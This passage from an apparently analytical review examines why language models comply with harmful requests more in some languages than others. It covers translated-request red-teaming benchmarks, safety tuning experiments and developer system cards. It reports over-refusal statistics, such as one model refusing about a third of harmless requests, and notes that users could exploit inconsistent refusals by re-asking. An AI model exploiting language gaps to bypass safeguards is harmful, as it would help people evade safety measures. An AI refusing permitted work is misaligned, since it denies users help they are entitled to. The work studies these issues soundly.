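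If the amount of pretraining text makes the difference, languages with little text should be harder for every model, and most of the pattern should appear in γ. If safety training makes the difference, the pattern should vary by developer, which would appear in δ. A large δ doesn't prove that safety training is responsible, since developers also choose different pretraining data, but it can't be explained by a cause that affects all models alike.

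### Models that are least safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe compliance rate of the ten languages. These configurations were more vulnerable in English than in Swahili or Javanese, even though every developer probably had more English text than Javanese. The 22 are all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude.

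The 22 configurations provide less independent evidence than 22 separate models would, because the 61 configurations come from only 16 models, most of which appear with four different settings. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, 6 of the 16 were least safe in English, about the same share. A company may also use similar safety training for all its models, so the evidence is closer to three independent cases than to 22.

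Grok accounts for most of the effect. Across all its configurations, its unsafe compliance rate is 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. The difference is largest in the versions that answer without first reasoning at length, where the rate is 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. In the reasoning versions, the rates are 10.0% and 6.8%. DeepSeek's overall rate is only about 3%, so its reversal probably involves small differences.

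When a weakly trained model is less safe in English than in a scarcer language, the difference is mainly in whether it refuses, and less in how competently it helps. Supporters of the data-abundance view could reply that such a model does the most harm in the language it knows best, and that Grok may look safe in Javanese only because it can't follow the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this by having another model look for signs that Grok had failed to understand the language. It found them in 2.2% of responses in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, and leaving these out moved each language's rate by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of requests and responses from configurations that were least safe in English. Typically, the English response complied in detail and the response in the scarcer language was a short refusal.

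The reversal could also come from the test, since translating the English requests may make them sound more formal or less threatening. But that should shift every model's results in the same direction, and OpenAI's GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese on the same requests.

A second benchmark, XSafety, supports the general finding but differs on which models are least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues ran 53 of the configurations on it once, and again 22 were least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations in that group. Six of XSafety's ten languages differ from MultiJail's, which may account for some of the change. Whether a given model is least safe in English therefore depends partly on the requests and on which other languages are tested.

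The language of a request, by itself, tells us little about whether the result will be safe. Zhang and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen safe result as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. Predicting from the average rate in each language scored 0.531, and the full statistical model scored 0.940. When they hid all the results for one language, the full model still scored 0.875. Which model received the request and what the request asked for therefore matter much more than the language.

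Some of the study's other results favour the data-abundance view. After allowing for γ, 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The figure was 34% for Swahili and 17–27% for the other seven languages. Models were also less consistent in the languages with the least data, often refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on the next. A single test would miss this inconsistency, and a user could exploit it by asking again.

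A few of the largest gaps come from translation errors in the benchmark. The translators rendered "hot-wire a car" in Bengali as warming a car up, and only 43% of responses to the mistranslated request counted as safe. That one request accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of τ. Deng and colleagues aimed for translations that native speakers would pass more than 97% of the time, but native speakers recruited by Zhang and colleagues found noticeable problems in 11% of 945 translations. Such errors explain only about 1% of the variation in τ, so they distort the results for individual requests far more than the comparison of languages.

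Nobody has explained why English would be a model's least safe language. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may aim for different balances of helpfulness and safety. For example, a developer who makes a model less restrictive by tuning it mainly on English conversations might loosen its behaviour more in English than in other languages. That would be an effect of training after pretraining, as expected under the second view, but xAI has not published enough for anyone to check.

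### Eight open models in sixty languages

MultiJail covers only ten languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, present MSafeTemp, a dataset whose evaluation set covers 60 languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Zulu. They started from 200 harmful English requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Google's Gemma 4 turned each request into a sentence frame, translated the frame and filled it with suitable details in the target language, producing up to 15 versions of each request per language. Other models checked the results. They also made harmless versions from the same frames to measure over-refusal, and a smaller set of requests with local references, which the figures below leave out.

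The table gives unsafe compliance rates for eight models that anyone can download. The first column covers the 200 original requests, and the second covers English versions made the same way as the translations.

| Model | Original English | New English versions | Mean of 59 translations | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
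| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, most clearly shows the risk of testing only in English. It complied with none of the original requests but with 13.7% of the translations. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B has no gap on average, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B is less safe in English than in the average translation. Llama's 13.0% rate on the original requests is only 26 out of 200, and the rate falls to 8.0% on the new English versions in the second column. Llama is still less safe in English in this fairer comparison, but the difference shrinks from almost 8 points to less than 3.

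On a second set of 500 requests in 44 languages, Olmo was again less safe in translation, and Llama was again less safe in English. Gemma had been slightly less safe in English on the first set, but on the second it was less safe in translation, complying with 3.2% of the translated requests and 0.8% of the English originals. Small gaps like Gemma's probably depend more on the choice of requests than on the model.

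GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is safe in nearly every language but refuses about 32% of harmless requests. It is just as cautious in English, where it refuses 36%. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, since native speakers agreed that a request was harmless only 65% of the time. When they disagreed, it was often because they thought a fictional or softened version was still harmful. But Qwen was equally safe and refused only 3.5% of the same requests, so a model doesn't need that much caution to be safe across languages. Qwen did refuse 17% of the harmless requests in the second set, which suggests that its good balance on the first doesn't hold everywhere.

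Comparing models also suggests that multilingual pretraining isn't enough to make a model safe in other languages. About 40% of the pretraining data for the Swiss model Apertus was in languages other than English, far more than usual. Yet Apertus-70B is nearly as unsafe in translation as Olmo, a mainly English model.

The results for individual languages are less tidy than the averages. Neuwinger and colleagues describe Llama as most vulnerable in English, but its rate is higher in Yoruba (16.0%), Nepali (15.7%), Japanese (14.5%) and Bengali (14.0%) than even on the original English requests. The low average comes from languages such as Dutch (0.4%), Spanish (0.5%) and Galician (1.0%). The Japanese rate is hard to explain by data abundance, since there is vastly more Japanese text online than Galician. Meta's list of supported languages for Llama 3.3 fits somewhat better, since it includes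 Hindi (5.6%) and Thai (4.5%) but not Bengali or Japanese. But it also omits Dutch and Galician, so developer support can't be the only factor.

Olmo's results fit the data-abundance view better. Its rate of harmful answers is 2.4% in French and 3.0% in Chinese, but 25.1% in Bengali and 25.8% in Albanian. However, the rate is higher in Greek (24.4%) than in Yoruba (16.8%) or Zulu (15.2%), which have less data. Olmo may understand too little Zulu to give many harmful answers.

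The same caution applies to Qwen. Neuwinger and colleagues report that it gave harmful answers to 1.2% of requests in Zulu, but that figure doesn't measure how often it refused. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, the older, smaller Qwen2.5-7B refused far less often in low-resource languages. Both results could be true of the same model if most of the answers it gave when it didn't refuse were useless.

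### Safety training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues also changed the safety training while leaving the pretraining as it was. This can show what caused differences between models, which comparing finished models can't. They took 2,000 harmful English requests, none from the HarmBench test, and expanded them into 44 languages with the same method. They tuned four small models on refusals of the harmful versions and helpful answers to the harmless ones, mixed with general instruction data. Gemma 4 wrote the responses, and another model checked them.

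After this supervised tuning, they applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. The pairs came from the tuned model's own responses. The table shows average results on the multilingual HarmBench requests.

| Model | Unsafe compliance before | After supervised tuning | After DPO as well | Harmless requests refused, before | After both steps |
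|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 6.0% |

The three models that started with high rates of unsafe responses became much safer without any more pretraining. Some of Olmo's gain came from refusing more requests of every kind, but Llama's over-refusal rose by less than a point and Apertus-8B's fell. The models therefore learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with nearly the same wording.

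The HarmBench evaluation also included 16 languages that weren't in the training set, including Hausa, Zulu, Nepali and Welsh. Neuwinger and colleagues report that safety improved in these languages almost as much as in the 44 that were. Several of the 16, such as Bosnian and Galician, have close relatives in the training set. Croatian and Serbian speakers readily understand Bosnian, and Galician is close to Portuguese. Basque and Georgian have no such relatives. Unless the gain was much smaller than average in languages like Hausa, a developer wouldn't need safety examples in every language to protect its speakers.

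The training may work less well than the table suggests. The training and test requests came from the same procedure, so the models may partly have learned to recognize its style. Results on two outside tests were mixed. The rate of unsafe responses to the Aya red-teaming prompts fell in every model, but it was already 2.1% or less. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, which measures toxic text in many languages, Olmo and Apertus-v1.5 improved, but Apertus-8B got worse, and so did Llama, from 4.4% to 6.1%. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also dropped from 84.0% to 68.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues think better general instruction data might reduce this loss.

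### Why an earlier experiment found so little

These results seem to contradict those of Shen and colleagues, whose safety training barely helped in low-resource languages. The two experiments differ in so many ways that both results could be right.

Both models have roughly seven to eight billion parameters, but Meta pretrained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, so Llama 3.1 had probably learned much more of the scarce languages to begin with. Shen and colleagues also used Llama 2 before it had any tuning, whereas the Llama 3.1 model that Neuwinger and colleagues used had already been through Meta's own safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues may have been extending an existing behaviour, which is easier than teaching it from nothing.

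The training data also differ. Shen and colleagues tuned their model on responses people had preferred in general conversations, which aren't always refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues built their examples to teach refusal and had a much stronger model write the responses in each language. Shen and colleagues' examples didn't make their model safe even in English, so their results don't show how well good training would work in Hausa.

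The third difference is the training method. Neither supervised tuning nor DPO relies on a reward model like the one that failed in low-resource languages in Shen and colleagues' study. Most of the improvement in the newer experiment came from supervised tuning, so Lucas and colleagues' claim that safety training after pretraining is ineffective in such languages seems too broad.

The experiments also score responses differently. Only Shen and colleagues left out irrelevant answers, so the 78% and 2% figures aren't directly comparable. This can't account for the whole difference, because the newer study found large drops by its own scoring. Tuning Llama 2 on the MSafeTemp examples would help to settle the question. If it became nearly as safe as Llama 3.1 in Hausa, the earlier safety examples were the problem. If it improved in French but not in Hausa, the problem was the shortage of pretraining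 data.

### Safety by language in Anthropic's system cards

All of the models above are small, cheap or open. For the strongest commercial models, most of the evidence comes from their makers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives results for three models in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Hindi, which has the least text online of the seven. It reports how often each model responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones.

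| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, English | Hindi | Harmless requests refused, English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.64% | 98.06% | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.00% | 99.32% | 0.25% | 0.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.37% | 99.59% | 0.39% | 1.11% |

All three models were slightly safer in Hindi than in English. English was the least safe of the seven languages for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the second least safe for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 gave four times as many harmful responses in English as in Hindi, though both rates were below 2%. It also refused nearly three times as many harmless requests in Hindi as in English. It seems to be generally a little more cautious in Hindi, as one would expect if it were less sure what requests meant. Mythos Preview's results were almost the same across languages.

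Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses the same seven languages but gives only combined figures. The model responded harmlessly to 96.3% of harmful requests when used directly, and to 98.5% in Anthropic's own app, where it receives extra written safety instructions. This 2.2-point difference is larger than the difference between any two languages for any of the three models in the April card. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but it fits the view that what developers do after pretraining matters more than which of these languages a person uses.

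However, seven languages are very few, and all of them have many internet users and plenty of text, so none is in the low-resource tier. They don't show how the companies' safety training covers Yoruba, which nobody outside the companies knew in 2023 either.

### Whether every tested language has passed a threshold

Pretraining data could still matter despite the flat line in safety across Anthropic's seven languages, because the effect of more data can level off. Perhaps a model needs only a certain amount of text in a language to understand harmful requests in it. Russian and Hindi would then be equally safe because both are far above that amount.

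The Apertus-v1.5-8B results in MSafeTemp closely fit this pattern. The model's unsafe compliance rate is 5% or less in 54 of the 59 translations. The exceptions are four African languages, Yoruba (15.5%), Hausa (11.1%), Zulu (9.0%) and Swahili (8.4%), and Welsh (6.8%). A test without those five languages would have found almost no gap. GPT-OSS is far safer, but its rates are also uneven. They are highest in Zulu (3.1%), Basque (2.4%) and Amharic (2.3%), and round to 0.0% in Spanish, French and Chinese.

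Qwen's results are harder to explain with a threshold. If Qwen3.5-27B is safe in Yoruba and Zulu because it has passed the threshold there, the threshold must be very low for that model, perhaps because text in other languages also helps. That may be true, but supporters of the view need to say in advance where the threshold lies for a given model. Otherwise they can explain any flat curve or gap by choosing the threshold afterwards. The natural way to set it is to measure how well the model understands harmless text in each language, and then see whether safety deteriorates only where understanding does.

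A threshold also can't explain differences among languages that are clearly above it. If Grok understands both English and Bengali, a threshold predicts that it should be about equally safe in both, but it is much less safe in English. The most plausible combination of the two views is that safety training has little effect in a language until the model has seen a minimum amount of pretraining data in it, and that safety training accounts for much of the variation above that minimum. Adding safety examples should then help a great deal in Hindi and hardly at all in a language such as Kamba, unless the model has seen far more Kamba than Llama 2 had.

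Even this combination doesn't fully explain the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The model was less safe in 15 of the 59 translations than on the new English versions. Nine of those 15 languages use non-Latin scripts, compared with only about a third of all the languages tested. The nine include Japanese, Korean and Greek, none of which is short of text.

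## The view that languages differ in too many other ways: script and structure

Japanese and Korean use different scripts from English and also differ in structure, normally putting the verb at the end of a sentence. Either difference might help explain why Llama-3.3-70B was less safe in those languages. People who hold the third view think such differences complicate every comparison between languages. Nobody assigned the amount of text in each language at random, so languages with little text tend to differ from English in other ways too.

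Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, note that the high-resource languages of Western Europe tend to have fairly simple word structure. Languages with more complex words are more often low-resource, and they more often use non-Latin scripts, which take up more storage for the same content. A researcher who sorts languages by amount of text therefore also sorts them, roughly, by script and grammar.

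The strong form of the sceptical view is that script or structure causes the safety gaps, and that more text would do little to close them. The weaker form is that text may matter a great deal, but comparing languages can't show how much. The weaker form is much easier to defend, and if it is right, languages are a poor dose-response test whatever causes the gaps.

### How a script effect can look like a data effect

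Suppose a model is tested in ten languages, five with plenty of pretraining text and five with little. It refuses 90% of harmful requests written in the Latin alphabet and 60% of those in any other script, regardless of the amount of text.

| | Latin alphabet | Other scripts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 4 languages at 90% | 1 language at 60% | 84% |
| Low-resource | 1 language at 90% | 4 languages at 60% | 66% |

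The high-resource group is 18 points safer, and the correlation between resource group and refusal rate is 0.6. But among languages that share the Latin alphabet, the model refuses 90% of requests in both groups, so a researcher who hadn't recorded the scripts would wrongly report a clear effect of data.

Even that comparison is fragile because it depends on one low-resource language. If the language were Nigerian Pidgin, the 90% might come from its resemblance to English, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that data never matters. If all five low-resource languages used other scripts, no analysis of these ten languages could separate the effect of script from the effect of data.

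### Facts that don't cross from one script to another

The best evidence that script matters comes from tests of factual knowledge. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) studied five open models that reason at length before answering. They used ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, two sets of questions about local facts that a model has probably read in only one or a few languages. Each question has a source language, in which the fact is best documented, but the researchers can also ask it in another language, such as asking about a Serbian monastery in English.

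They then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each property of a question adds to the chance of a correct answer while the others stay fixed:

chance of a correct answer = model + source language + b × reading score + c × same script + d × same family + e × same language

The first two terms account for some models being better than others and some source languages having harder questions. The reading score is the model's accuracy on Belebele, a comprehension test in which the passage contains the answer, so it measures how well the model reads the language of the question without requiring outside knowledge. The last three terms are yes-or-no comparisons between the language of the question and the source language.

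A shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Accuracy was nine or ten points higher when the reading score was ten points higher. Sharing a language family, or even a language, made no statistically significant difference once the formula included script. Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that the language barrier in these tests is mainly a script barrier. If so, a model should transfer facts more easily from Spanish to Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use the Latin alphabet, than from Hindi to English, which are distantly related but use different scripts.

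The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the two similar figures. Bandarkar and colleagues also give raw accuracies on ECLeKTic for three of the models, and these differ by only 6 to 7 points between shared and different scripts, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on the controls. A regression designed for yes-or-no outcomes gave almost the same results as the original, but it used the same controls.

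None of those controls measures the amount of text. The reading score is a partial proxy, since models read better in languages with more training text, but it doesn't measure how often a particular fact appears. Of the 12 languages in ECLeKTic, seven use the Latin alphabet, while Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Chinese each have a different writing system. Pairs of different languages that share a script are therefore almost always Latin-script pairs. Speakers of those languages may also write more about each other's countries, in which case some of the apparent script effect would be due to the amount of text.

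A follow-up experiment by Bandarkar and colleagues gives more direct evidence that script plays a part. They supplied the key name in a question, in its original spelling, at the start of the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 when they matched. Matching a name to its spelling in another script is evidently one difficulty, but removing it closed only a small part of the gap. They also tuned two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about how a name might have changed in translation. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 15.1% to 16.3% on questions in non-Latin scripts, and from 20.1% to 20.8% on those in the Latin alphabet. These small gains required no further pretraining.

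Scripts also coincide with regions, which makes less controlled evidence hard to interpret. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on spatial reasoning in eight languages. The scores fell into three clusters: English, Spanish and German; Chinese, Japanese and Korean; and Arabic and Thai. Pan and colleagues describe these as script groups, but Arabic and Thai share neither a script nor a language family. Something else probably explains why they cluster, perhaps a smaller amount of training text.

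### Why the same sentence needs more tokens in some scripts

A model reads text as tokens, which its developers usually choose with an algorithm. One common algorithm starts from single bytes, the basic units of computer storage, and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. After tens of thousands of merges, most common English words are single tokens. A language that is rare in the sample gets few merges of its own, so its words stay split into several tokens.

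Some scripts also start at a disadvantage. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character takes three. The Hindi greeting "namaste" takes 7 bytes in Latin letters and 18 in Devanagari, so the algorithm needs more merges to turn the Devanagari version into one token. Yoruba is written in the Latin alphabet, but some of its letters, such as ẹ, also take three bytes.

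Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, found that the tokenizer of XLM-R, a multilingual model, averages 2.4 tokens per word in Chinese and 1.4 in English. At these rates, a Chinese passage takes up more of a model's context window, and a fixed number of training tokens covers less content.

Tokenization is hard to control for because the number of tokens a language needs depends both on its script and on its share of the text used to train the tokenizer, which is smaller when data is scarce. Adjusting for tokens per word therefore removes some of the effect of data along with the effect of script. The reading score in Bandarkar and colleagues' regression has the same drawback for estimating the effect of data, since how well a model reads a language depends largely on how much text it was trained on in that language.

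### Word structure, tokenization or too little data

Languages also differ in how they build words. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, string together parts that each have one meaning. For example, *evlerimizden*, "from our houses", consists of *ev* (house), *ler* (plural), *imiz* (our) and *den* (from). Fusional languages, such as Spanish, combine several meanings in one ending. The *-o* of *hablo*, "I speak", marks the person, the number and the tense.

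Arnett and Bergen confirmed earlier findings that language models do worse in agglutinative languages. The difference appeared even among 1,989 small models, each trained on a single language with matched token counts. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. They tested three possible reasons for the difference.

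Across 22 languages, tokenizers found the tested boundary between word parts more often in agglutinative words (66%) than in fusional ones (53%). This is evidence against one proposed explanation, that tokenizers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places, as in splitting "books" into "boo" and "ks". Finding the boundary more often also had no clear relationship with perplexity.

Tokenizers encoded agglutinative languages less efficiently, using 3.5% more tokens for the same content, but this didn't predict perplexity. How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for word structure.

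The remaining explanation was that agglutinative languages had received less training data than it seemed. If a language needs three bytes where English needs one, 30 megabytes of it contain as much content as 10 megabytes of English. Arnett and Bergen used Goldfish, a set of monolingual models whose training data had been scaled to correct for this difference. The models' average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen conclude that dataset size, properly measured, explains the gap and that word structure makes no language inherently harder to learn.

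If they are right, much of what looks like a structural confound comes from mismeasuring how much pretraining data each language has, which would support the data-abundance view. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) dispute their conclusion in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. They found that only three languages appeared in all three tests and that the tokenizers and models also changed, so any of these changes could have made the gap shrink. If word structure made no difference, a gap as large as the one that remained would appear by chance about one time in 13, which is not strong evidence that the gap has gone.

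Poelman and colleagues also doubt that perplexities are comparable between languages. In an invented example, a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on a question about playing chess, while an English model has 22 on one correct translation and 18 on another, so the choice of translation determines which model looks better. They also don't accept that scaling by bytes removes word structure from the comparison, because writing systems reflect how a language builds its words.

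They propose training two models for each language with the same tokenizer, design and test text, one on a fixed number of bytes and the other on the scaled amount. Comparing the two would isolate the effect of scaling within each language. No one has done this yet. Arnett and Bergen have made badly placed word cuts a less likely explanation for the gap, but they haven't shown how much of it comes from structure and how much from data.

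### Grammar questions about thousands of languages

A larger sample of languages makes it easier to compare several explanations. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with multiple-choice questions about the structure of 2,660 languages, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. The correct answers came from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database compiled by linguists. GPT-4o, the best of the three, averaged 36.7%, which is better than guessing (23.4%) but worse than always choosing the most common answer to each question (53.9%).

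For 100 languages with fuller records, Arčon and colleagues used eight properties of each language to try to predict whether a model's accuracy would be high, medium or low. The number of Wikipedia articles was the most useful property for all three models, followed by a rating of the language's digital resources. Grammatical similarity to English came next, and language family came last. For GPT-4o, the importance scores of these four properties were 0.148, 0.125, 0.105 and 0.019.

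This ranking supports the data-abundance view, with similarity to English as a secondary influence. However, the properties overlap, and the prediction method tends to favour properties with many possible values, such as article counts, over broad categories. The questions were also in English and tested knowledge of facts about languages, not the ability to use them. A model could learn from an English textbook that Zulu has click consonants without being able to read a sentence of Zulu.

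### Languages in which models do better than in English

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, tested comprehension directly. In one of their 40 short scenarios, the reader learns that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then has to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native-speaker linguists adapted the scenarios from English into 11 other languages, and 40 native speakers of each language took the same test as the models. The table shows estimated accuracy for eight of the 12 languages.

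| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| Chinese | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Turkish | 96% | 78% | 85% | 88% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

English ranked sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3, well behind Spanish and Italian for both models. Grok-3 did as well in English as in Spanish and Italian. GPT-4o did better even in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has a tiny fraction of the text available in English. All three models did worst in Japanese, but native speakers found the Japanese version the easiest or close to it, so a bad translation probably isn't the reason.

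The amount of text in each language can't alone explain this order. Transfer between related languages might explain Catalan's score, because a model can use much of what it learns from Spanish and Italian, but it doesn't explain why English does worse than Spanish. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that tokenizers may suit some languages better than others. Every scenario also joins two simple statements in much the same way, so English might do worse only because that construction is harder for models in English.

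Moskvina and colleagues looked for causes by regressing accuracy on similarity to Spanish, similarity to English, script and number of speakers. All three models did better in languages with vocabulary closer to Spanish. Similarity to English had a weaker effect and, for GPT-4o, was associated with slightly lower accuracy. The number of speakers mattered more among languages with non-Latin scripts, and the researchers take this as a sign that models need more data in those scripts.

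These findings are suggestive at best. Spanish was chosen as the reference point after the results had shown that models did well in it, so the finding that resembling Spanish helps is partly circular. Only five of the 12 languages use non-Latin scripts, and models did worse in Japanese, which has well over 100 million speakers, than in Greek, which has little more than a tenth as many.

### What this implies for safety

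Nearly all of this evidence concerns capability, so applying it to safety requires an inference. A model might plausibly fail to connect a poison's name in Thai script with what it learned about that poison in English. It might then miss the danger in a question, but it would probably also give a less useful answer. A script barrier could therefore lower refusals without raising unsafe compliance.

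The safety results are hard to reconcile with script as the main cause. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was far safer in Chinese and Russian than in Igbo, which uses the Latin alphabet. The five languages in which Apertus-v1.5-8B was least safe are also usually written in Latin letters, as are Javanese and Swahili, the languages in which Zhang and colleagues found the most requests that were harder to handle safely than in English. Complex word structure is also hard to reconcile with the results as the main cause, because GPT-4 was almost never harmful in Turkish. Script may still matter for particular models, as Llama-3.3-70B's results suggest.

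The strong form of the sceptical view therefore looks wrong for the largest gaps, but the weaker form still holds. Yoruba and Zulu have little text, little safety training and grammar unlike that of English, and ruling out the alphabet doesn't tell us how much each of these contributes to the gap. The language difficulty (γ) that Zhang and colleagues estimated doesn't tell us either, because it combines everything that makes a language harder for all models.

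### Why ten languages can't support many controls

Researchers usually control for other differences between languages by adding them to a regression, but this requires many languages. The ten that Zhang and colleagues tested use six scripts. English, Italian, Vietnamese, Swahili and Javanese use Latin letters, while Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai and Korean each have their own script. The ten also belong to eight language families, and only English, Italian and Bengali share one. The regression would have to estimate one number for the baseline, one for the effect of the amount of text, five to compare the scripts and seven to compare the families. That makes 14 unknowns for ten languages, so infinitely many combinations of values would fit the results perfectly.

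Broader categories reduce the number of unknowns but don't solve the problem. Suppose a researcher records only whether each language uses the Latin alphabet and whether it is Indo-European. Among the three low-resource languages, Bengali is Indo-European and doesn't use the Latin alphabet, while Swahili and Javanese use the Latin alphabet and aren't Indo-European. Any difference between Bengali and the other two could therefore come from script or from family, and the researcher can't tell which from these data.

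Adding control variables can also make a regression seem to explain differences in safety when it doesn't. In a regression on n languages, k variables unrelated to safety will still explain k/(n − 1) of the variation on average. Moskvina and colleagues' regression has 12 languages and five terms besides the baseline, so unrelated variables would explain an average of 5/11, or about 45%, of the variation between languages.

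Large numbers of responses can obscure this weakness. Moskvina and colleagues report extremely small p-values, but their regression has no term for unexplained differences between languages, so it treats thousands of answers in one language as nearly independent evidence about script. Guo and colleagues compared models with brain scans of people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French, and found a relationship with grammatical distance. They warn that three languages leave about one degree of freedom for that relationship, and that standard p-values make it look more certain than it is. They therefore also estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole languages, which gave a wider range, and they recommend a test on at least ten languages. Even ten languages would be enough to test only one or two such variables.

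### Matching languages and matching models

Matching avoids some of these problems by comparing languages that differ mainly in how much text exists. Galician and Spanish are a good pair because they share a script and have very similar grammar, but Spanish has far more text. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B was almost equally safe in both.

The more alike two matched languages are, the more a model can transfer from one to the other. Spanish and Portuguese text probably teaches a model a lot of Galician, so the effective difference in training data is much smaller than the difference between the amounts of Galician and Spanish text. Less similar pairs reduce this problem but differ more in grammar and vocabulary. Matching is therefore most useful alongside a measure of how much training on each language improves the model's ability in the other.

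Researchers can also compare similar models on the same languages. Guo and colleagues compared Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, whose training data was about 90% English, with Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese model of the same size and design whose data was about 55% Chinese. They measured how well each model's internal activity predicted the brain activity of English and Chinese listeners, as a fraction of the best achievable score. LLaMA-2 scored 0.85 for English and 0.50 for Chinese, while Baichuan2 scored 0.59 and 0.85. If English were easier to model, Baichuan2 should have scored higher in English too. Differences between the groups of listeners can't explain the reversal either, because both models were tested on the same scans.

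The same comparison would work for safety, although predicting brain activity is very different from refusing a harmful request. If the amount of pretraining text matters most, a model trained mainly on Chinese should be safest in Chinese. The two models would also need the same safety training, since a Chinese company will probably write more of its safety examples in Chinese.

### One language in two scripts

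The cleanest way to isolate the effect of script is to use a language written in two scripts (digraphia). *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) lists Serbian, Malay and Punjabi as examples. Serbian is especially convenient because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a computer can convert one to the other without changing the words or grammar.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian to study five of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence have no tokens in common. To see whether the models still represented them alike, Karne used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Karne measured overlap as the number of features active for both versions divided by the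 number active for at least one.

The features for the same Serbian sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Rewording a sentence within one script changed the features slightly more than switching scripts did, with an overlap of about 0.54. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, so script may be less of a barrier for larger models.

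This doesn't contradict the large script effect on factual questions. Karne tested only 30 everyday sentences and their rewordings, and a model may represent an ordinary sentence similarly in both scripts but fail to recognize a rare name. Overlapping features also don't guarantee equally good answers or equally reliable refusals. A direct safety test would be to send the same harmful and harmless requests in both Serbian scripts and compare the refusal rates. A large difference would show that script, or the tokenization that comes with it, can affect safety even when grammar and meaning stay the same.

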